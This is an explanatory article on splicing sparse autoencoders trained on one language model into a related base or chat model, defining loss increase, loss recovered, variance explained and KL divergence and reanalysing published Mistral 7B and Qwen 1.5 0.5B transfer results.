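# Downstream loss recovered when a sparse autoencoder is spliced into a different model

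## What it means to splice a sparse autoencoder into another model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as sums of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to break an activation vector of several thousand numbers into a short list of parts that a person can inspect one at a time. They train each SAE on one model, usually at one layer. But many language models come in closely related versions, most often a base model and a chat model made from it, and an SAE trained on one version may also work on the other. To test this, researchers can splice the SAE into the second model, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's output, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

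### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the standard type of language model, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

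An early layer can affect a later one only through the residual stream, so replacing the stream with an SAE's output is a demanding test. In the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that this replacement hurt prediction more than replacing the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer. Their explanation is that one sublayer adds only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole.

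The stream is also crowded. Halfway up a 50-layer model, by the estimate of Elhage and colleagues, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many interpretability researchers suspect that models cope by storing far more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions, and an SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its definition is short:

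$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The entries of $f(x)$ are the latents, which far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column of $W_{dec}$ by that latent's value and adds everything up to give the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few latents active. The training objective usually doesn't include the language model's own prediction error, so the SAE isn't trained directly to keep that error low after splicing.

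L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. These SAEs have about 64,000 latents for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, with either 50 or 100 latents active on each token. Any comparison of SAEs should account for L0, because an SAE that uses more latents can usually reconstruct more. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of equal width on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Those with an L0 of 32 captured about 68% of the variance in the activations, and one with an L0 of about 100 captured 76%. The researchers decline to rank the designs on that evidence because L0 differs between them.

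A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents on every token in any model, but a JumpReLU SAE keeps every latent whose value passes a learned threshold, so it may keep more of them on another model's activations. Using more latents can improve the reconstruction while making it less sparse, so the L0 measured in the new model should be reported with the loss.

### Why a base model's SAE fits into a chat model at all

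Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of documents, so it continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it on instructions, conversations and preferred answers to produce a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned or instruct model. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights but not the architecture. Layer 20 of the chat model therefore produces vectors with the same number of dimensions as layer 20 of the base model, and the base model's SAE can take them as input without modification.

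Matching lengths do very little to guarantee that an SAE will work in another model. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on one model could therefore be useless in another that produces identical text. Transfer depends on the chat model having started from the base model's weights, and on how far fine-tuning then changed them.

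### The splicing procedure

The source model is the one whose activations the SAE learned from, and the host model is the one that receives it. The test itself takes five steps:

1. Run the host on a text and record its loss with nothing replaced, the clean loss. This is the cross-entropy, which averages over all tokens the negative logarithm of the probability that the host gave to the token that actually came next.
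2. Run the host on the same text again, up to layer $l$, and take the activation vector $x$ at each token.
3. Encode and decode each $x$ with the SAE to get $\hat{x}$.
4. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ and let the remaining layers finish the forward pass.
5. Read the new loss and subtract the clean loss. The difference is the loss increase.

The weights of the host model and the SAE stay fixed throughout. Many papers then convert the loss increase into a percentage, called the loss recovered, by comparing it with the increase caused by removing the layer's activations entirely.

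Some seemingly minor details affect the result. Later attention layers combine information across tokens, so a bad reconstruction at one token can worsen predictions at later ones. Experimenters also have to decide which positions count. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated most of their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens from the averages. Developers commonly rescale activations to a standard size before training and fold the scaling factor into the SAE's weights afterwards, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did in *Llama Scope* for their suite on Llama-3.1-8B. That factor comes from the source model, so if the host's vectors are systematically longer or shorter, a transferred SAE with fixed thresholds will switch on too many latents or too few.

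### Four cells, and the comparison that counts

Two models and two SAEs give four possible combinations.

| | Base model as host | Chat model as host |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the base model | native | transferred |
| SAE trained on the chat model | transferred | native |

A native SAE is spliced into the model it was trained on, and a transferred SAE is spliced into a different one. If the base model's SAE is spliced into the base model and then into the chat model, the difference in how much it increases loss reflects both the transfer and the change of host model. The two models have different losses on the same text even without an SAE, their later layers may react differently to an error of the same size, and the chat model's activations may be harder for any SAE to reconstruct.

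Comparing down a column avoids this problem, since the host model and the text stay the same and only the SAE changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base SAE raises the loss by 0.10 in the base model and by 0.20 in the chat model, where the chat model's own SAE raises it by 0.19. Only 0.01 of the chat model's increase then comes from using the base SAE instead of the native one, although the row alone would suggest that transfer doubles the damage. The row can also hide damage from transfer. If the base SAE raises the loss by 0.10 in both models but the chat model's own SAE raises it by only 0.03, transfer adds 0.07 even though the row shows no difference.

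The native SAE is a fair baseline only if it has the same width, a similar L0, and as much training data as the transferred SAE. Lieberum and colleagues came close to this with Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on the chat model at three layers, using two of the widths they had used for the base model and the same number of training tokens for each. They also used the same training documents, but wrapped them in the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. They then spliced both kinds of SAE into the chat model and scored them on 1,024 rollouts, which are texts the chat model had generated. These results fill the right-hand column of the table, the one that matters to people who study chat models. The lower left cell, for the chat SAE in the base model, has less practical use but helps with diagnosis. If the chat SAE did well in the base model while the base SAE did badly in the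 chat model, that would suggest that fine-tuning had added directions and kept most of the old ones.

### Which models have SAEs of their own

The main reason to reuse an SAE is to avoid the computation and storage needed to train a new one. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. They used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes.

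Some of this storage now looks unnecessary. Koriagin and colleagues showed that an SAE can train repeatedly on a smaller set of stored activations with negligible loss of quality, which cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. The reduction was smallest for the widest SAEs, and their longest runs used 1.28 billion tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope used. Even with less storage, full coverage still requires training an SAE for every layer of every fine-tuned version, and one base model can have a great many versions.

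So the teams that release large suites have had to choose, and most of them put the base model first.

| Suite | Source | SAEs from base models | SAEs from chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | Gemma 2 9B, three layers |
| Llama Scope (2024) | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes, all layers | the same five sizes, all layers |
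| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen Team | six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | Qwen3.5-27B, all layers |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | He and colleagues | none | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, layers 0 to 8 |

People who want to study refusals, or any other behaviour that fine-tuning instils, need the chat model. Anyone who studies these behaviours in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope is already using a transferred SAE, even if they haven't checked how well it transfers. New models are also released before their SAE suites. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, trained an SAE from scratch for the chat version of Gemma 4 because Google had not released one at the time.

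Qwen-Scope covers seven Qwen models, and for six of them the SAEs were trained on the base version. A month later, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these models are closer to what people deploy. They promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

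Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B appear in both suites, but the two sets of SAEs differ in too many ways to make a good four-cell test. The Qwen-Scope SAEs are TopK, have an L0 of 50 or 100, and were trained on Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. The instruct SAEs are JumpReLU, have a target L0 of 80 or 160, and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Any of these choices could cause a difference in loss between the two, even if fine-tuning had no effect.

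Gemma Scope 2 is the exception to the pattern, since every Gemma 3 SAE in it has a counterpart for the chat model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made those counterparts by taking the base model's SAEs and continuing to train them on the chat models' own responses. Comparing the two therefore measures the gain from the extra training, but the native SAE is not an independent baseline because its training started from the transferred one.

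### What a small loss increase can establish

After the splice, the later layers of the host receive nothing from layer $l$ except the reconstruction. If the loss barely rises, that is causal evidence that the source model's directions cover the part of the host's activations that matters for predicting the next token, at least on the text tested.

Recovered loss is weak evidence that the latents have kept their meaning. The host model receives only the sum $\hat{x}$, so the loss doesn't depend on which latents produced it. Because there are many more latents than dimensions, quite different combinations can add up to nearly the same vector. A latent that was active on apologies in the base model could be active on every polite sentence in the chat model, with other latents making up the difference and no noticeable change in the loss.

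Average loss can also hide features that the SAE fails to capture. When Lieberum and colleagues ran base SAEs on the chat model's rollouts, the reconstructions looked worse when measured by explained variance than by loss. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones with little influence on next-token prediction. If so, missing the new features would barely change the result of a splicing test, even though they may well be what a researcher is looking for in the chat model.

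Learning what a single latent does requires intervening on it. He et al. added the direction of one latent to the residual stream at layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, the model's refusal rate rose from 68.5% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% on harmless ones. When they used a random latent instead, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 2.3%. Their SAE was trained on the same model, so the result is not evidence about transfer, but repeating the experiment with a base model's SAE would directly test whether a latent's label still holds in the chat model.

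## How the damage is measured: variance explained, loss increase, loss recovered and KL divergence

Researchers who splice an SAE into a host model usually report some combination of four measures. Variance explained compares the host's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions of them. Loss increase, loss recovered and KL divergence compare the host's predictions before and after the SAE is spliced in.

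| Measure | What goes in | Value for a perfect reconstruction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | activations and reconstructions | 100% | no lower limit, at most 100% |
| Loss increase | clean loss and spliced loss | 0 | can be negative, no upper limit |
| Loss recovered | clean, spliced and ablated loss | 100% | no lower limit, can pass 100% |
| KL divergence | clean and spliced next-token probabilities | 0 | never negative, no upper limit |

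The measures can disagree about the same SAE, and papers sometimes use one name for two different formulas.

### Variance explained, centred and uncentred

At each token the SAE makes an error, which is the difference between the activation $x_i$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared length of these errors divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean, $\mu$. Variance explained is what remains:

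$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \mu\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

Lieberum and colleagues used this centred version for Gemma Scope. An SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would explain 0% of the variance, and one with larger errors would get a negative score. This can happen to a transferred SAE if the host's activations switch on too many latents and the reconstruction's norm is much too large.

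Other papers divide by the squared length of the activations instead of their squared distance from the mean:

$$\text{uncentred variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$$

Llama Scope (He and colleagues) used squared length. So did *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of SAEs for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Under this measure, an SAE scores 0% if it returns the zero vector for every token. The total squared length equals the total squared distance from the mean plus $N\|\mu\|^2$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The uncentred score is therefore never lower than the centred one, and the gap widens as the mean gets longer.

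Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and its activations on two tokens are (10, 2) and (10, −2). Their mean is (10, 0), and only the second coordinate distinguishes the two tokens.

| Reconstructions | Squared error per token | Centred | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 1 | 75% | 99.0% |
| (10, 0) and (10, 0) | 4 | 0% | 96.2% |
| (10, −2) and (10, 2) | 16 | −300% | 84.6% |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 104 | −2,500% | 0% |

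In the second row, the SAE has lost everything that distinguishes the tokens, but its uncentred score is still 96%. In the third row, it has swapped the tokens, and its uncentred score is 85%. A reader can't compare an uncentred percentage with a centred one without knowing the length of the mean vector.

Neither version of variance explained depends on how the error affects the host model's predictions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares SAE reconstructions with random vectors that lie equally far from the original activations. Variance explained would be the same for both, but the reconstructions changed the model's predictions more. The difference appeared across the whole distribution of tokens, so a few bad tokens can't account for it.

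### Pooled and per-token averages

The formulas above are pooled, meaning they sum the errors and the variance over all tokens before dividing. One can also calculate a ratio for each token and then average the ratios. Wang and colleagues divide one average by another, which is equivalent to pooling. The Llama Scope paper gives a formula for a single vector and doesn't specify how to average across tokens.

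Variance explained can differ greatly depending on whether errors are pooled across tokens or averaged as per-token ratios. Suppose one token has a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 1. Pooling gives 1 − 11/101, or 89%. Averaging the two ratios gives 1 − (0.1 + 1)/2, or 45%. Pooling gives most of the weight to activations far from the mean, whereas a per-token average can drop sharply because of small errors on activations close to the mean.

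*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports both mean squared error and variance explained for several SAEs tested in the chat version of Mistral 7B. If variance explained is pooled, dividing the error by the unexplained fraction gives the variance of the activations, which must be the same for every SAE tested on the same tokens. In a test that included a few extremely long vectors, the chat model's own SAE had an error of 1,054 and explained 69.4% of the variance, which implies a variance of about 3,400. The base model's SAE had an error of 724,350 and explained 32.2%, which implies a variance above one million.

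The variance explained figures, 32.2% for the base SAE and 69.4% for the native SAE, can't both come from pooling, because the base SAE's squared error was 687 times as large. Per-token averaging would explain them, since it divides each token's error by that token's own distance from the mean. When the researchers left out the extremely long vectors, the two SAEs' results implied almost the same variance, so the averaging method made little difference there.

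### Loss increase

Let $p$ be the clean host's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the spliced host's. If $t_i$ is the token that actually came next and $c_i$ is the text before it, the loss increase over $N$ tokens is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p(t_i \mid c_i) - \log q(t_i \mid c_i)\big]$$

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A loss increase of 0.10 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the host assigns to the correct tokens has fallen by about 10%. Lieberum and colleagues used loss increase as their primary measure of reconstruction quality and FVU as their secondary one.

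The loss increase depends only on the probability of the correct token at each position, so it stays the same if the splice rearranges only the probabilities of the other tokens. Increases and decreases in loss at different positions can also cancel out, so an average change of zero doesn't show that the predictions are unchanged.

The average increase in loss can be negative. Wang and colleagues found that splicing SAEs with few active latents into early layers of the diffusion model Dream-7B reduced its loss, but they found little or no such effect in Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. Kissane and colleagues measured a fall in loss of 0.08 nats when they spliced the Mistral chat model's own SAE into it at the tokens of users' prompts. They warn that these results are hard to interpret, since instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write.

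The loss increase also varies with the text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of documents. The SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suspect that the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English.

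Random variation is another difficulty. One measurement of how the loss increase changes with a token's position in the text was so noisy that it showed only signs of a slightly lower value at the first few tokens.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered relates the loss increase to the damage from removing the layer's activations, usually by zero ablation, which sets every activation vector at the layer to zero:

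$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

For the base SAE in Mistral's chat model, Kissane and colleagues report a clean loss of 1.70, a spliced loss of 1.80 and a zero-ablated loss of 10.37:

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%$$

The denominator is large, so each percentage point corresponds to 0.087 nats. If the spliced loss were 12, worse than with no activations, the score would be about −19%. If the splice reduces the loss, the score exceeds 100%. In the test on user prompts, the clean loss was 3.25, the spliced loss 3.17 and the ablated loss 11.63, and the researchers reported 100.9% recovered.

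The zero-ablation loss of 10.37 is ln 32,000, the loss of a model that gives the same probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Mistral 7B's vocabulary. Mistral's layers contain no bias terms, so if the residual stream is zero at every position, it stays zero through all the later layers and the output is uniform. Zero ablation thus compares the spliced host with a model that has no information about language, including which words are common.

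Almost any working language model would score well on that scale. Another model with a loss of 2.57 on the same text would recover 90%, although its typical probability for the correct token would be less than half the clean host's.

Mean ablation replaces every activation with the mean vector $\mu$ instead of zero. This preserves whatever all positions have in common, so later layers may still favour frequent tokens, and the ablated loss is usually lower. Suppose mean ablation gave a loss of 7.00 (an invented number) in the Mistral example. The same splice would recover (7.00 − 1.80)/(7.00 − 1.70), or 98.11%. The unrecovered share would grow from 1.15% to 1.89%, even though the loss increase is the same.

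Even mean ablation does severe damage in the residual stream, because it removes everything the earlier layers computed from the text. Lieberum and colleagues note that mean-ablating the stream increases the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer's contribution to it. The same loss increase from splicing in an autoencoder therefore gives a higher percentage of loss recovered in the stream than at the output of one sublayer.

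The two kinds of ablation correspond to the two kinds of variance explained. An SAE that always returns the mean scores 0% on centred variance explained and on loss recovered with mean ablation, while one that always returns zero scores 0% on uncentred variance explained and on loss recovered with zero ablation. A paper that reports uncentred variance explained and uses zero ablation is therefore using the more lenient reference point for both metrics.

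The ablated loss also depends on which positions the experimenter ablates. When Kissane and colleagues restricted the intervention to text the chat model had generated, the ablated loss was 12.92, well above the loss from a uniform guess. Presumably the untouched positions still fed information into the later layers, and the model made confident but wrong predictions. A higher ablated loss makes a given loss increase look smaller as a percentage.

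Researchers can also average loss recovered in two ways: by calculating the ratio for each item and averaging the ratios, or by calculating one ratio from the average losses. The documentation for a software library, AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score*, gives a formula for the first. Its example has a clean loss of 2, a spliced loss of 3 and an ablated loss of 5, so two thirds of the loss is recovered. With an invented second item whose losses are 4, 4.5 and 5, the first method gives 58.3% and the second gives 62.5%. The first method also becomes unstable when ablation barely changes an item's loss, because the denominator is close to zero.

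### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the two hosts' probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c)}{q(v \mid c)}$$

Researchers calculate KL divergence at each position and average over positions. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, because $q$ can give almost no probability to a token that is likely under $p$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number.

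KL divergence doesn't use the token that actually came next, so it measures how far the splice has changed the host's predictions, whether for better or worse. This makes it suitable for testing whether an SAE preserves a model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Like the loss, it can't show whether individual latents have kept their meaning.

### When the loss increase equals the KL divergence

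Suppose that the next token is a random draw from the clean host's own probabilities. The expected loss increase at that position is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim p}\big[\log p(t \mid c) - \log q(t \mid c)\big] = \sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c)}{q(v \mid c)} = D(p\,\|\,q)$$

A host that generates text at temperature 1 draws every token this way. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. The average loss increase on such text estimates the average KL divergence, provided that the clean host generates the text without discarding unlikely tokens and the average includes only the generated tokens, not the prompt.

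Lieberum and colleagues sampled the rollouts for their base-to-chat test at temperature 1. They report the results as loss increases, but these should also be estimates of KL divergence if the sampler did not alter the model's probabilities.

Most tests use documents that people wrote. If $r$ stands for the probabilities with which tokens really follow the text $c$ in those documents, the expected loss increase is

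$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim r}\big[\log p(t \mid c) - \log q(t \mid c)\big] = D(r\,\|\,q) - D(r\,\|\,p)$$

Loss increase is the host model's loss on a text with the autoencoder spliced in, minus its loss on the same text without the autoencoder. It is negative when the splice improves the model's predictions of that text.

In an invented example, two next tokens are possible and each occurs half the time, so $r$ is (0.5, 0.5). The clean host is overconfident and predicts (0.9, 0.1), and the splice changes this to (0.7, 0.3). The loss falls by 0.42 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.12 nats. On text sampled from the clean host, the same splice would raise the loss by 0.12 nats on average.

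A chat model evaluated on web documents may be a similar case, because fine-tuning has moved its predictions away from that kind of text. If a base SAE fails to reproduce part of what fine-tuning added, the loss on web documents could rise only slightly, or even fall.

When the text is generated by greedy sampling, in which the host always picks its most probable token $t^*$, the loss increase is the average of $\log p(t^* \mid c) - \log q(t^* \mid c)$. This measures only how much the log-probability of the host's first choice falls. In the two-token example it is 0.25 nats, about twice the KL divergence.

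The loss on greedy text can also stay the same when the host's predictions change. If the clean host assigns probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to three tokens and the spliced host assigns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.22. If the splice raises the probability of the host's first choice, the loss falls.

Greedy text is also unusually easy to predict for the host that generated it. Kissane and colleagues used greedy rollouts to test on chat text and measured a clean loss of only 0.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of 85% per token. The same model had a clean loss of 1.70 on the Pile, or about 18% per token.

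### What current evaluation suites calculate

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, provide a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Their loss recovered is the formula given above, with zero ablation. They calculate it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in contexts of 128 tokens, and leave out the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. The suite also includes a KL score, which Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write out as

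$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{splice}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

where the two terms are the KL divergences that splicing and zero ablation cause. Since KL divergence can't be negative, this score never passes 100%, unlike loss recovered. It does fall below zero if the splice changes the predictions more than zero ablation does.

For a good host on ordinary text, the KL score and loss recovered should be close. When zero ablation produces a uniform guess over $V$ tokens, the KL score's denominator, $D_{\text{zero}}$, is $\ln V$ minus the entropy of the clean predictions, and the denominator of loss recovered is $\ln V$ minus the clean loss. If the host's predictions match the text, its entropy and loss are equal on average, and the loss increase equals the KL divergence, so both the denominators and the numerators agree. In the unmodified Gemma 2 2B, Gupte and colleagues found an average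 KL score of 98.7% over all layers and a loss recovered of 98.6%.

Later studies have largely kept these definitions. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) and an audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), both use the two scores from the suite. The audit compares how much each score differs between SAEs with how much it fluctuates between checkpoints of the same SAE. On four SAEs with different designs, this signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for variance explained, 10.4 for the KL score and 8.4 for loss recovered. Several of the suite's other tests had ratios of 2 or less. The KL score may be steadier than loss recovered because it uses all the probabilities at each position instead of one.

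A stable score can still be a poor measure of an SAE's usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, yet explain nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen throughout training did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence than fully trained ones. A version that allowed only small adjustments to the decoder came close to the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

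No published base-to-chat test appears to tabulate KL divergence. The nearest equivalent comes from pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Gupte and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on intact models into versions of those models with the smallest half of the weights pruned.

| Host | KL score | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, intact | 98.7% | 98.6% | 88.1% |
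| Gemma 2 2B, pruned | 96.8% | 96.2% | 79.3% |
| Pythia 70M, intact | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Pythia 70M, pruned | 64.2% | 87.4% | 55.9% |

In Pythia 70M, a very small model, pruning lowered the KL score by 28 points but loss recovered by only 5. Part of this gap may come from the two scores' different denominators. We would also expect a gap if the pruned model predicts the text poorly, because a splice can then change its predictions a lot without making them much worse.

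In Gemma's middle layers, the KL score fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%. But scores fell by more than half on a test of whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The researchers didn't train new SAEs on the pruned models, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from transferring the SAEs and how much from changes in the model itself. They also say their results may not cover instruction-tuned models, among other cases.

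Adding KL divergence to a base-to-chat test would take little extra computation. The forward passes that give the clean and spliced losses already produce both sets of next-token probabilities, so the experimenter only has to compare the two before discarding them.

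## The first base-to-chat measurements: Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B

In July 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda published an interim report that tested base and chat SAEs on both the base and chat models, for three pairs of models. They wanted to know what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and whether researchers need to train new SAEs after each fine-tune. SAEs transferred fairly well between Mistral 7B and its Instruct version, and between the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its chat version. They failed to transfer between the two versions of Gemma 1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually heavily.

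### How the study was set up

For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream near the middle of the network. They used the stream entering layer 16 of 32 in Mistral and layer 13 of 24 in Qwen. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the Qwen SAEs had 32,768. The researchers trained all four SAEs on text from the Pile, using 800 million tokens for Mistral.

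The training closely followed a recipe that Conerly, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. These SAEs use a ReLU, which keeps positive latent values and sets negative ones to zero. A penalty during training keeps most latents inactive, but the number of active latents (L0) can still change when the SAE is moved to another model. It rose in two of the study's four transfers and fell in the other two.

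Kissane and colleagues tested the SAEs on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile. They added no chat formatting, so the chat and base models both read plain documents. They also excluded extreme-norm activations, which are vectors far longer than average and occur mostly at the first token of a text. These made up about 0.2% of positions in the two Mistral models and less in the Qwen models, but transferred SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them made the results clearly worse.

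Every SAE was trained on the Pile, so neither the native nor the transferred SAEs had the advantage of test text that was closer to their training data.

### Mistral 7B

| Host | SAE trained on | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | Instruct (native) | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
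| Mistral Instruct | base (transferred) | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral base | base (native) | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral base | Instruct (transferred) | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

In the Instruct model, the base SAE raises the loss by 0.10 nats and the native SAE by 0.08. Both figures are differences between rounded losses, so the percentages of loss recovered give a better estimate of the gap. Zero ablation raises the loss by 8.67 nats, and the base and native SAEs leave 1.15% and 0.99% of that unrecovered, or 0.100 and 0.086 nats. Using the base SAE instead of the native one therefore adds about 0.014 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.4%. For comparison, fine-tuning raised Mistral's clean loss on this text by 0.19 nats.

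The reconstructions differ more than the losses do. Variance explained falls from 69.2% with the native SAE to 60.9% with the base SAE, and the mean squared error is 26% larger. The base SAE does slightly worse even though it has 25% more latents active.

Transfer works much less well in the other direction. The Instruct SAE raises the base model's loss by 0.28 nats, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE. The same calculation from the percentages gives an extra loss from transfer of about 0.17 nats, more than ten times the extra loss in the Instruct model. The Instruct SAE's mean squared error on the base model is 48% larger than that of the base model's own SAE.

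Kissane and colleagues describe the loss recovered as "extremely similar" when an SAE is spliced into the other model. Even the worse transfer loses only two percentage points. In nats, "extremely similar" is accurate for the base SAE in the Instruct model but not for the Instruct SAE in the base model.

The base SAE raises the loss by 0.10 nats in the Instruct model, less than the 0.12 in the base model it was trained on. The Instruct model's own SAE raises it by only 0.08 there, so the smaller increase is not evidence that transfer helped.

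### Qwen 1.5 0.5B

The researchers put the Qwen figures in an appendix and described them as similar to Mistral's. The loss recovered is similar, staying above 95% in every cell, but the details are quite different.

| Host | SAE trained on | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat | chat (native) | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
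| Qwen chat | base (transferred) | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen base | base (native) | 22 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
| Qwen base | chat (transferred) | 44 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |

In the chat model, the native SAE reconstructs activations more accurately, but the base SAE increases the loss less. The base SAE explains 59.2% of the variance, compared with 76.1% for the native SAE, and its mean squared error is 74% larger. On the Pile, however, the base SAE raises the loss by 0.24 nats, while the native SAE raises it by 0.43.

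Qwen's chat model had a lower loss with the base SAE than with its own SAE, but this doesn't by itself show that the base SAE suits it better. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen's clean loss on this text by 0.70 nats, so a splice that loses some of the effects of fine-tuning could score well without being faithful to the chat model.

The native SAE was also a weak baseline. For a later post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the same four researchers trained new SAEs on the same layer of the same Qwen models, with the same number of latents but more of them active. On the Pile, the new SAE for the chat model had an L0 of 63, explained 80.8% of the variance and raised the loss by 0.28 nats. That increase is much closer than the first native SAE's to the 0.24 nats of the transferred SAE in the original study. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because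 the researchers wrapped the Pile documents in chat formatting the second time. Still, much of the base SAE's apparent advantage may come from the poor performance of one very sparse native SAE.

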